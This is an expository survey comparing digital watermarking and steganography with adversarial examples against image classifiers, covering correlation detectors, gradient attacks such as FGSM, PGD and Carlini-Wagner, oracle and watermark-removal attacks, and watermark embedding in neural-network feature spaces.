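# Watermarking, data hiding and adversarial examples: shared methods, attacks and defences

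## How hidden signals and adversarial examples work

Digital watermarking and adversarial machine learning both deal with small, deliberate changes to images, recordings and other data. A watermark is a faint signal added to a picture or sound file so that a detector can find it later. An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, altered slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. In both cases the change affects a program's output, but a person normally doesn't notice it. Engineers have worked on digital watermarks since the early 1990s, when the internet made copying easy. Research on adversarial examples in deep neural networks dates from 2013. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) argues that the two communities developed similar attacks and defences without noticing it.

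### Watermarks and hidden messages

Data hiding starts from a cover, the original image or recording. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) treats watermarking as a communication system in which the cover is the channel. An embedder takes the cover and a message and produces a marked copy that looks the same. The copy then goes through compression, cropping or a deliberate attempt to remove the mark, and an extractor tries to recover the message. A multi-bit watermark carries a string of bits, such as a number identifying who received a copy of a film. A zero-bit watermark carries no message, so a detector checks only whether the mark is present.

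Steganography uses many of the same techniques as watermarking, but its messages have to escape notice, while a watermark has to survive even if everyone knows it is there. The field's standard story comes from Simmons (1984), *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, and is retold in *Public-Key Steganography*. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, and the warden can monitor everything they send each other. They hide the plan in innocent-looking letters, and they fail as soon as the warden detects that a letter contains something hidden, even if the warden cannot read it. Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999), in *Information Hiding*, drew the same contrast between imperceptible copyright marks and military communications that conceal a message's existence.

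Steganalysis is the detection of hidden messages. A steganalyst has the suspect file and some knowledge of what ordinary files look like. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels depend on one another in fairly regular ways, because most neighbours show the same surface under the same light. The simplest steganographic method overwrites the lowest bit of each pixel with a bit of the message, which changes the pixel by at most one grey level out of 256. The eye misses these changes, but they depend on the message rather than the scene, so they disturb the dependence between neighbours. Steganalysts model that dependence in natural images and train a classifier to detect deviations from it, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*.

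The basic watermarking scheme works by addition and correlation. Cox, Kilian and colleagues (1997), in *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia*, proposed a watermark that consists of independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. Write the image as a list x of N pixel values and the secret pattern as a list w of the same length. In the simple version that Quiring and colleagues set out, the embedder computes

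x̃ = x + w

and the detector multiplies the suspect image by the pattern, pixel by pixel, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. For a marked image the total is x·w + w·w. The term x·w measures chance agreement between the picture and a random pattern, and its positive and negative products largely cancel. The term w·w is a sum of squares, so nothing in it cancels.

In an invented but realistic example, an image has 512 × 512 pixels, and its values have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels after the average brightness is subtracted. The pattern randomly raises or lowers each pixel by one grey level. Then w·w is 262,144, while x·w varies from pattern to pattern with a standard deviation of 50 × 512 = 25,600. The mark therefore adds about ten standard deviations to the detector's result, even though each pixel changes by only one grey level. With the threshold halfway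 between zero and w·w, the detector would wrongly flag one or two clean images in ten million.

Watermark designers have to balance invisibility, robustness and message length (the payload), which Fernandez draws as the corners of a triangle. In the same example, the embedder can send 64 bits by dividing the image into 64 groups of 4,096 pixels, adding the pattern in a group to write a 1 and subtracting it to write a 0. Each bit is then only 1.3 standard deviations from the chance level, and the decoder would misread about one bit in ten before any compression or cropping. Doubling the strength of the pattern cuts that to about one in two hundred but makes the change more visible. Practical schemes do much better, for instance by fitting the pattern to the cover, but they face the same trade-off.

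Fernandez also requires security, meaning protection against intentional attacks. In the simple scheme, anyone who learns w can subtract it from a marked picture or add it to an unmarked one. The pattern therefore has to depend on a secret key. Vukotić, Chappelier and Furon (2020), in *Are Classification Deep Neural Networks Good for Blind Image Watermarking?*, ask that the owner be able to renew this key easily after a leak. They also ask for a guaranteed false-alarm rate, the share of clean inputs that a detector wrongly flags. Fernandez estimates that a rate of one in a thousand would produce millions of false detections a day at Facebook. A multi-bit decoder can meet a strict limit by counting matching bits. If the owner expects a particular 32-bit message and accepts up to two wrong bits, a clean image that decodes to random bits passes about once in eight million trials.

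### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" and posed the problem as a search for the smallest harmful change. Take an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l. The attacker wants the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᴺ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The condition on f requires the wrong label, and the condition on the range keeps every pixel value between black and white, so that the result is still an image. The problem is hard to solve directly because the label changes abruptly from one class to another. Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a loss that falls as the network's output approaches the label l. They then adjusted the weight to find a small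 perturbation that produced that label.

This is a targeted attack because the attacker chooses which class the network should output. An untargeted attack is easier, since any wrong class counts as success.

The method succeeded for every sample on every network that Szegedy and colleagues studied. On AlexNet, an image classifier, they altered correctly recognised photographs so that the network labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 grey levels. A test on handwritten digits showed that the size of the distortion does not fully explain the effect. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white, left the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly.

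The direction of the change is what matters, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to change every pixel by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This shifts the output by εmN, where m is the average magnitude of a weight and N is the number of pixels. The total effect therefore grows with the size of the image, even though the limit per pixel stays fixed. Correlation can detect a faint watermark for the same reason, and Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography".

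Deep networks are not linear, and how well the linear explanation applies to them is disputed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that the network's score for the target class changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the adversarial direction contains more non-linearity than a random one. Both findings can be true, because the score's slope can change slightly many times while the score still follows a nearly straight line overall. The 2019 result rules out the strict assumption that the network is exactly linear around the image, but it is weaker evidence against the looser idea that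 many small aligned changes add up.

### Measuring the size of a change

Attack papers mostly use three measures of the difference between the altered image and the original. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit on L∞ lets the attacker alter every pixel as long as no value changes by more than that limit.

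Watermarking papers often give the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels. For 8-bit images it is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the mean of the squared pixel differences and 255 is the largest possible value. If every pixel changes by one grey level, the MSE is 1 and the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(65,025), or about 48 dB. Higher values mean a closer match, and each doubling of the change costs about 6 dB. The ostrich images come out near 44 dB. Vukotić and colleagues call the distortion of two earlier neural watermarking schemes "quite high" at around 35 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 4.5 grey levels.

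None of these numbers measures visibility. Changing one black pixel to white in a 512 × 512 image gives a PSNR of 54 dB, better than the 48 dB of the one-level change, although a viewer may spot the white pixel and will never see the one-level change. L∞ ranks the two changes in the opposite order. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and they designed a separate attack for each of L0, L2 and L∞.

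### The standard gradient attacks

Most attacks on neural networks rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, can also compute this one with little computation.

Goodfellow and colleagues used it in the fast gradient sign method:

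x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

L is the loss, θ the network's parameters and y the correct label. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only its sign at each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that label. In the best-known demonstration, on the image classifier GoogLeNet, ε was 0.007, which on that network's internal scale is the smallest step of an 8-bit image, the 48 dB change worked out above. On handwritten digits, giving a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9% required a much larger ε of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white.

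One step of fixed size is quick but crude. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness. They turned the original problem round: instead of looking for the smallest change that alters the class, they fixed a set S of allowed perturbations and looked for the one with the highest loss. Each step is

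xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)))

The attacker starts at a random point in the allowed set around the image, computes the gradient at the current point, and takes a step of size α. If the step leaves the allowed set, the projection Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. With an L∞ limit, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value.

Such a search may not find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks had very similar heights, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better. They acknowledge that the experiment does not rule out rare, isolated peaks that are far higher.

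Carlini and Wagner returned to the smallest perturbation and built a slower, more precise attack. Their L2 version solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), with x′ = ½(tanh(v) + 1)

f(x′) = max(A(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

In this formula, f is a penalty rather than the classifier. Zₜ is the network's raw score for the target class t, before the final layer converts scores to probabilities, and A is the highest raw score among the other classes. The penalty falls as Zₜ rises relative to A, and stops falling once Zₜ exceeds A by κ. When κ is zero, the target class only needs to score just above the others. A larger κ produces a more confident mistake but usually requires a larger perturbation. The attacker adjusts the variable v instead of the pixels. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, every value of v gives a valid image, so the optimiser needs no clipping. The constant c balances keeping the perturbation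 small against making the attack succeed, and a binary search looks for the smallest c that still works.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found that the best gave about three times less distortion than the worst, the cross-entropy loss that earlier papers had favoured. The choice of target matters about as much. On handwritten digits, their best penalty needed an average L2 change of 1.94 for the easiest wrong class, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. These changes are so small that rounding the pixels to whole grey levels can make the attack fail, so it includes a further search to correct for rounding. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3, a large image classifier, by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, the same bits that the simplest steganography overwrites.

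The new attacks targeted defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. This defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded every time.

DeepFool, another common method, is untargeted. It treats the network as if it were linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where the classifier's label changes. It repeats this until the image's label changes.

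### What the attacker knows

All of these formulas need the gradient, so they assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker knows neither and has to work from the network's outputs, or without any. Quiring, Arp and Rieck point out in *Forgotten Siblings*, the later version of their paper, that a service that returns numerical scores reveals more per query than one that returns only a class.

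A black-box attacker can still use gradients by training a substitute model that imitates the target, attacking the substitute, and submitting the result to the target. This depends on transferability, the tendency of a perturbation made against one model to work on another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transferability on handwritten digits with two neural networks of different sizes. Examples made for the smaller network caused errors on the larger one 6.6% of the time, and examples made for the larger network caused errors on the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Stronger random noise caused no errors on either.

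Those rates are modest, partly because a search for the smallest perturbation stops just past the attacked model's boundary, and another model's boundary lies in a slightly different place. An attacker who accepts more distortion can push the example further past the boundary. Carlini and Wagner did this by raising κ, and the high-confidence examples they made on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled network.

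## Where the two problems match and where they differ

A black-box attacker who submits images and reads yes-or-no answers has much the same task whether the program recognises animals or detects watermarks. Quiring and colleagues based their comparison on this case. They described attacks from both fields in one notation, which let them transfer attacks and defences between the fields in three case studies. Much of the notation only renames existing concepts, but it shows which parts of the match are exact.

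### The correspondence

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as pixel values or counts of words in an e-mail, and treats it as a point in a feature space. A watermark detector also works on a point, in a media space of pixel values or audio samples. Many watermarking schemes first convert the image to frequencies or project it onto a secret set of directions, but the result is still a list of numbers. The classifier f and the detector g each divide their space in two and return 1 on one side of the boundary and −1 on the other.

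| | Machine learning | Watermarking |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Feature space | Media space |
| Decision | Classifier f | Detector g |
| Two sides of the boundary | Two classes | Marked and unmarked |
| Tolerance of ordinary variation | Generalisation | Robustness |
| Attack on the answer | Evasion attack | Oracle attack |
| Attack on what the owner keeps private | Model extraction | Watermark estimation |

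The generalisation row is the least obvious. A robust watermark has to survive compression and denoising, so the marked side of the detector's boundary contains many variants of the same picture. Similarly, a classifier's "dog" region contains many different images of dogs.

The result of an evasion attack is an adversarial example. In an oracle attack, the attacker has access to a working detector, for instance in a media player that refuses to play marked films, and keeps altering a marked image until the detector no longer reacts. Quiring and colleagues wrote the two attacks as

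minimise d(t) subject to f(x + t) = y*

minimise d(t) subject to g(x̃ + t) = y⁻

Here t is the change, d measures its size, y* is the class the attacker wants and y⁻ means "no watermark". The upper line is the search for the smallest harmful change from the previous section, with t in place of r. The lower line is the same problem, except that it starts from a marked image x̃ and has only one useful target. Neither line depends on how f or g was built, so a method that uses only their outputs works on both. With more than two classes, the attacker still has to cross only one boundary into the chosen class.

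In the other pair of attacks, the attacker wants a copy of the boundary itself. Quiring and colleagues measure success by the share of test points on which the copy f̂ and the original disagree:

(1/|U|) · Σ d(f(x), f̂(x)) → 0, summed over all x in a test set U

In this formula, d is 0 if the two outputs agree and 1 if they don't. This is a weak test for a watermark, because a detector with a false-alarm rate of one in a million labels almost every clean image "unmarked". A copy that always outputs "unmarked" would agree with it nearly everywhere and contain nothing of the pattern. Quiring (2021), in *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space*, tightened the definition for watermarks by requiring the copy to agree with the detector at every point of the media space. The attacker's gains also differ. A stolen classifier helps the attacker prepare evasion attacks and may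 reveal something about the training data, while an estimated watermark lets the attacker remove the mark cleanly and forge it onto other pictures.

An adversarial perturbation can also be compared with the watermark itself rather than with its removal. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, describe both as moving an image into a target region of feature space, which represents the message for a watermark and the wrong class for an adversarial example. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) starts from a similar observation, that watermark embedders and attackers both look for an invisible change that triggers a detector. Its attack embeds a second watermark on top of the first. Combined with a classifier that identifies the first scheme, this cut the share of correctly decoded bits by 25% to 48%. The two comparisons are compatible because embedding and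 removal cross the same boundary in opposite directions.

### A linear example

The correlation detector from the previous section shows how large these changes need to be. Take an image of 256 × 256 pixels, so N is 65,536, and suppose that the pixel values are independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 50 grey levels. The embedder again adds a secret pattern w of +1s and −1s. The detector computes the normalised correlation

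c(z) = (1/N) · Σ zᵢwᵢ

and reports a watermark if the result exceeds 0.5. For an unmarked image the products are random and c has a standard deviation of 50/√N, or 50/256, which is about 0.2. Adding the pattern raises c by exactly 1, because every wᵢ² is 1. Unmarked images therefore score around 0 and marked ones around 1, both give or take 0.2. About one clean image in 200 passes the threshold by chance, far too many for real use, but the example is easier to follow with small numbers.

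Now suppose that an attacker knows w. The cheapest way to lower c by 0.5 is to subtract half the pattern:

t = −½w

Any part of a change at right angles to w would make the change longer without affecting the sum. Each pixel moves by half a grey level, which puts the average marked image on the threshold with a PSNR of 54 dB. Image files store whole grey levels, so the attacker might instead change a random half of the pixels by one full level. This has almost exactly the same effect on c but lowers the PSNR to 51 dB. About half of the marked images would still score slightly above the threshold. Subtracting 0.9 of the pattern brings about 98% of the marked images below it.

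An attacker who doesn't know w can barely change c with changes of this size. If each pixel moves up or down by half a level at random, c typically changes by 0.5/256, or about 0.002. A random change would typically need an amplitude of about 128 grey levels, half the range from black to white, to shift c by 0.5.

A linear classifier computes the same kind of sum, with learned weights in place of the secret pattern. Suppose its weights are also +1s and −1s and the boundary is at zero. With nothing embedded, a typical image scores about 0.2 above or below zero. Moving each pixel by 0.2 of a grey level in the direction set by its weight brings that image to the boundary. The required change is 50/√N, so it shrinks as the image grows, from 1.6 grey levels for 32 × 32 pixels to 0.05 for 1024 × 1024. These numbers illustrate the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. The aligned changes add up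 in proportion to N, while the score of an ordinary image grows only with √N.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the fast gradient sign method on a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at 0.25, the method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation did not look related to 3s or 7s.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests whether random noise is as harmless to deeper networks as the sum implies. If it is, training on noisy images should do little to protect a network against adversarial ones. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of fast-gradient examples, depending on the kind of noise. Training on adversarial examples instead cut the error rate on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

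The scaling with image size is less certain than the rest of the argument. It requires the scores of ordinary images to grow more slowly than N, as they do when pixels are independent. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, and training fits a classifier's weights to the differences between the classes. If the scores then also grow in proportion to N, a larger image gives the attacker no extra advantage.

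### What differs, and what follows from it

The training data restrict where a classifier's boundary can go, but a watermark designer can put the boundary almost anywhere, as long as the detector still finds the mark reliably. Quiring and colleagues conclude that a watermarking defence that introduces a new boundary won't necessarily suit a classifier. Defences that only roughen an existing boundary, or that look for suspicious queries, are more likely to suit one.

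Designing the boundary also makes some of its properties calculable. Broken Arrows, a watermarking scheme that Furon and Bas published in 2008 and that served as the target in a public hacking contest, projects the image onto M secret directions. It then checks whether the resulting vector lies inside a cone around a secret axis. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, give the false-alarm rate for one cone as

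P = 1 − I(cos²θ; ½, (M − 1)/2)

where θ is the angle between the axis and the side of the cone, and I is a standard function, the regularised incomplete beta function. The formula assumes that the vectors from unmarked images point equally in all directions. A designer can choose the angle to get the rate they want. Nobody can calculate in this way how often a classifier will mistake a wolf for a dog, because the answer depends on what wolves and dogs look like.

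The key is probably the most important difference. A watermark detector takes a secret key as well as an image, and it should remain secure when everything except the key is public. An ordinary classifier has no key, so nothing about it is hidden from a white-box attacker. Quiring and colleagues don't apply the white-box setting to watermarking, because an attacker who has the watermark or the original image has already succeeded. After a leak, the watermark's owner can draw a new key. In the linear example, subtracting half of the old pattern would typically shift the correlation with an independent new pattern by only 0.002. Retraining a classifier doesn't offer the same protection, because adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained networks.

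Many recent watermark detectors lack this advantage because they are neural networks without a key. Gesny and Giboulot point out that erasing and copying watermarks becomes trivial once such a detector is public.

*Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) objects to treating watermark security and adversarial robustness as the same thing. It defines security as the inability of unauthorised people to detect, remove, write or modify the hidden bits. Attacks from adversarial machine learning target only one part of the system, the step that turns an image into decoded values. The paper adds that researchers called these oracle or sensitivity attacks before neural networks. The objection seems right but incomplete. An attacker who makes a detector miss the mark in one image hasn't learned to read the mark or to forge it on another. But a watermark that anyone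 can erase has failed at its main purpose, whichever part of the system the attacker targeted.

The two problems also differ in where their classes come from. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues, 2018) compares adversarial machine learning with steganalysis. In both, someone alters individual pixels so that an image from one distribution passes as a member of another. But a classifier's classes come from the world. An attacker who makes a classifier read a 3 as a 7 can't change what 3s and 7s look like in general, and only has to get one image across the boundary. In steganography, the embedding method creates the class of images with hidden messages, so the steganographer can redesign the whole class and tries to make it so similar to ordinary images that no test can separate them. A watermark embedder also creates a class, but wants the detector to separate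 it from ordinary images as clearly as possible.

Schöttle and colleagues argue that detecting adversarial examples belongs with steganalysis rather than with watermarking. A larger perturbation moves an image further into the wrong class, which makes it harder to classify correctly, but it also makes the image look less like unaltered images. Steganalysts specialise in finding that kind of deviation.

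Bonnet and colleagues add a difference in the role of chance. Steganographic embedding is random, because the changes have to encode a message that could be anything. Two embeddings in the same cover almost never come out the same. If the embedder changes pixel i by ℓ grey levels with probability πᵢ(ℓ), the message can contain at most

R = −(1/n) · Σᵢ Σℓ πᵢ(ℓ) · log₂ πᵢ(ℓ)

bits per pixel, where n is the number of pixels. If every pixel of the 256 × 256 image goes up by one level with probability 5% and down by one with probability 5%, R is 0.57, or about 37,000 bits for the whole image. An adversarial perturbation carries no message, so R can be zero. The attacker is free to pick the single least detectable change that still fools the classifier. This gives an attacker who borrows steganographic tools an easier job than the steganographers who invented them. Bonnet and colleagues go further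 and call an attack a deterministic process that always produces the same adversarial image. That isn't true of every attack, since projected gradient descent often starts from a random point, but the attacker can do without randomness and the steganographer can't.

Some attacks have no counterpart in the other field. If many images carry the same watermark pattern, an attacker can average them. In the linear example, the average of 10,000 marked images contains the full pattern, while the variation from the pictures has shrunk to a standard deviation of half a grey level. The sign of each averaged pixel then gives the right value of w about 98% of the time. Quiring and colleagues report that the organisers of the contest on Broken Arrows released 10,000 images with the same watermark in its last round. In machine learning, an attacker can tamper with the training data, which is called poisoning.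 Quiring and colleagues saw no equivalent in watermarking in 2018, when detectors mostly came from a designer's formula, but a detector that learns from data could in principle be open to it.

### Earlier calls for a common field

Watermarking researchers had noticed the resemblance before Quiring and colleagues described it. In *Adversary-aware signal processing*, a keynote lecture at an information forensics workshop, Barni (2012) listed fields that make decisions in the presence of an opponent, including watermarking, image forensics, spam filtering, fingerprint and face recognition, and network intrusion detection. Barni complained that researchers in these fields hardly talked to one another and that "same solutions are re-invented again and again". Barni had been surprised to learn that adversarial machine learning had existed as a field since about 2004.

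One of the slides showed Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack on spam filters. The spammer doesn't know the filter's rule but can send it a limited number of test messages, and wants to find the smallest change that gets a message past it. This is the evasion problem above, and Barni presented it alongside oracle attacks on watermarks and similar attacks in image forensics. In *Coping with the enemy*, Barni and Perez Gonzalez (2013) then made what they called a "first attempt" at a unified framework. They concentrated on yes-or-no decisions and asked how an adversary could flip one with the least effort.

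Barni wanted more than a shared vocabulary, so the lecture modelled the problem as a game. The defender chooses which sequences of data to accept as genuine, with a limit on false alarms, and the attacker alters a sequence by up to a fixed amount. Barni derived the best strategy for each side when sequences are long and the defender looks only at how often each value occurs. The defender's best rule does not depend on what the attacker does. The same analysis gives the strongest attack under which two sources can still be told apart.

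An example from the lecture shows how noise differs from an attack. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and another is fair. If noise flips each result with a probability of 20%, the rates of heads become 74% and 50%, and a long series of tosses is still enough to tell the coins apart. An attacker who may change 20% of the results can turn heads into tails for the biased coin and tails into heads for the fair one. Both then show 70% heads, and no test on those rates can tell them apart. Barni suggested using "robustness" for surviving noise and "security" for surviving an attacker.

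The theory continued to develop within signal processing, for example in a doctoral thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarial Detection and Applications to Multimedia Forensics* (2016), but it doesn't seem to have brought the communities together. When Quiring and colleagues published their comparison, they cited the 2013 paper and still found that the two fields had overlooked their similarities. Part of the reason may be that the game's equilibrium was of little use for protecting an image classifier, which relies on far more than how often each pixel value occurs.

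### Shared geometry or a shared cause

The two optimisation problems have the same form, but that form also fits any program that sorts points into two groups, including the spam filters and fingerprint readers on Barni's list. The form also does not specify how far a typical point lies from the boundary, and adversarial examples are surprising because this distance is so short.

Some invisible change will always remove an invisible watermark, because reversing the embedder's change returns the image to the unmarked side of the detector's boundary. This is true whatever the boundary's shape. The owner can't eliminate this short path and can only hide it with a key. Nothing comparable guarantees that a small change will make a network label a photograph of a car "ostrich". Such changes exist because of something in the way networks learn, which needs a separate explanation.

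Small aligned changes that add up could be a shared cause, though how far they explain the weakness of deep networks is disputed.

An experiment by Gesny and Giboulot helps to separate the geometry of these attacks from their cause. They marked 200 photographs of 1024 × 1024 pixels with Broken Arrows and with two neural schemes, Videoseal and TrustMark, all at the same strength of 42 dB, or about two grey levels per pixel. The white-box attacker knew everything about each detector, including the key of Broken Arrows. Against the neural detectors, the attack needed a distortion of only about a quarter of a grey level (60 dB). Against Broken Arrows, the best possible attack succeeded on every image only at about two and a half grey levels (40 dB). Removing the designed watermark therefore took roughly as much distortion as the mark itself, while removing the neural ones took about an eighth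 as much. If anything, the true gap is larger, because the attack on Broken Arrows was a calculated optimum, while the one on the neural detectors was a search limited to 250 steps, which may have missed smaller distortions.

The attacker's problem had the same form in all three cases, so the form can't explain a tenfold difference. Gesny and Giboulot attribute the difference to blind spots that a finite training set leaves in a neural detector. The measurements fit that explanation, but also others, including the linear one. But Videoseal resists attack better than Broken Arrows when the attacker may distort the image more heavily, below about 35 dB, because passing the image through a neural compressor at reduced size removes the frequencies that carry the Broken Arrows mark.

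On this evidence, a designed watermark detector and an image classifier share a geometry, and the designed mark is easy to remove mainly because it is faint. A neural watermark detector very likely also shares the classifier's underlying weakness, though the exact cause of that weakness is still unsettled.

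## Embedding a message with the methods that fool classifiers

A watermark embedder can use the same sensitivity to invisible changes that makes a neural network a fragile classifier. The embedder picks a secret region in the space of the network's internal features, then alters the image by gradient descent, as an attacker would, to move the image's features into that region. The network's weights don't change. Later designs trained networks specifically to hide messages, which made embedding much faster but gave the owner weaker guarantees.

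### A secret cone in the feature space

Many watermarking schemes transform the image into a list of numbers, such as the strengths of its spatial frequencies, add the mark to those numbers, and reverse the transform to get an image back. Vukotić and colleagues replaced the transform with VGG19, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and used the output of one of its inner layers as the feature vector that would carry the mark. Such a network recognises a dog even if the picture is slightly rotated or cropped, so they hoped that a mark written in its features would survive the same changes. Wavelets and similar transforms lack this tolerance, so detectors that use them need the image in almost exactly its original position.

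The secret key is a direction a in the feature space, a vector of length 1. An image counts as marked if its feature vector u lies in the region

D = { u : |u·a| > ‖u‖ cos θ }

This region is a pair of opposite cones around the axis a, each with half-angle θ. Broken Arrows uses the same kind of region. With 4,096 features and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, θ is about 87 degrees. The cones can be this wide because two random directions in so many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. An unmarked vector's component along a is typically 1.6% of the vector's length, and the embedder has to raise it above 5.1%.

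A mark that only just crosses the boundary would not survive much processing, so the embedder maximises a measure of depth:

R(u) = (u·a)² / cos²θ − ‖u‖²

R is negative outside the cones, zero on the boundary and positive inside. Its value also indicates how much noise the mark can withstand. Random noise spread evenly over thousands of dimensions makes the vector longer but hardly changes its component along a, so the vector leaves the cone when the squared length of the noise exceeds roughly R.

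For a wavelet transform, a formula gives the best marked vector within a distortion limit, and the inverse transform turns it into an image. A network has no inverse, and the ideal vector may not correspond to any image. Vukotić and colleagues therefore advise against computing that vector first. They search over images directly:

maximise R(φ(x′)) subject to distance(x′, x) ≤ C

Here φ is the network's layers up to the chosen one, followed by a step that centres the features. The embedder solves the same problem as an attacker, raising a loss within a distortion limit, but with R in place of the classifier's loss. At each step it computes the gradient of R and moves the pixels in the direction that increases R, making smaller changes in flat areas such as skin or walls, where people notice them most easily. The search stops when the PSNR has fallen to a chosen value, usually 42 dB. In one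 illustrated case this took 10 steps, or 13 with the smaller changes in flat areas.

### Why the key is random

The false-alarm formula for Broken Arrows assumes that vectors from unmarked images are equally likely to point in any direction. Network features don't meet this assumption. VGG19's layers never output negative numbers, so the features of all images lie in one corner of the space. Subtracting the average and rescaling the features spreads them more evenly, but not perfectly.

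Vukotić and colleagues avoided the problem by treating the image as fixed and the key as random. If the owner draws a uniformly from all directions, the chance that a given clean image falls inside the cones is

P = 1 − I(cos²θ; ½, (d − 1)/2)

where d is the number of features and I is again the regularised incomplete beta function. The formula is the same as before, because only the angle between the vector and the axis matters, and a random axis produces the same angles as a random vector. But it now holds for any image, whatever the network does. The version printed in 2020 has a cosine where a sine belongs. Fernandez, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces*, give the correct form with a proof.

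The same calculation gives a p-value for a suspect image, which is the share of random keys that would match the image at least as well as the owner's key does. If the p-value is one in a million, someone would have to try about a million random keys to find another that matches as well.

The guarantee holds on average over keys, but an owner checks many images with one key. If the features of many clean photographs still clustered in one direction, a detector using a key near that direction would flag a lot of them. Fernandez and colleagues tested their own network for this, with the threshold set for one false alarm in a million. Their detector flagged none of 100,000 clean photographs from one collection and one of 1,281,167 from another, about what the formula predicts.

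### Which layer to mark

Vukotić and colleagues tested the scheme on 117 professional photographs, typically of 2048 × 1350 pixels. They marked different layers of VGG19 at 42 dB and computed p-values before and after a rotation of five degrees. These are their averages, taken on a logarithmic scale:

| Layer | Features | Marked image | After 5° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 802,816 | 10⁻⁶⁴ | 0.2 |
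| Fourth pooling layer | 100,352 | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻³·⁸ |
| First fully connected layer | 4,096 | 10⁻⁵·³ | 10⁻⁴·⁴ |
| Second fully connected layer | 4,096 | 10⁻⁴·¹ | 10⁻¹·⁷ |

A mark in the first pooling layer is overwhelming evidence if the picture has not been rotated, but after rotation one random key in five would match as well as the correct one. Early layers have many features the embedder can adjust almost independently, but each depends on a small patch of pixels in a fixed place. Deeper layers combine information from the whole picture, so a mark there survives movement better, but there is less room for it.

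The first fully connected layer was the best compromise. At 42 dB and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, a wavelet scheme found only about a quarter of the marks after a rotation of half a degree and none after one degree. The network scheme lost marks gradually as the angle grew, and it still found half the marks in photographs cropped to 90% of their content. It also detected marks in mirrored photographs, although it was not designed to. Vukotić and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, which show the same kinds of objects facing both ways.

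Wavelets did better under JPEG compression because they spread the mark over about a million coefficients instead of 4,096 features, and spreading protects a mark against noise. Vukotić and colleagues then retrained VGG19 from scratch on rotated, stretched and rescaled photographs, which took three weeks on one graphics card. They also pooled the features over overlapping regions. Both steps improved resistance to rotation, although the mark was slightly weaker against JPEG compression with this pooling than with a rival method.

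### Self-supervised features and longer messages

A classifier has to ignore details that don't help it distinguish its classes. Fernandez and colleagues suspected that this discards features that could carry a watermark, so they switched to DINO, a self-supervised method. DINO trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for differently cropped, blurred and recoloured versions of the same picture. This goal is close to what a watermark needs, which is to remain detectable after such edits.

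They also changed the embedding to make the mark work on average across altered versions of the image. At each of 100 gradient steps, the embedder randomly rotates, crops, blurs or resizes the current image and computes the gradient through that change. Attackers use the same method to make adversarial examples that survive processing.

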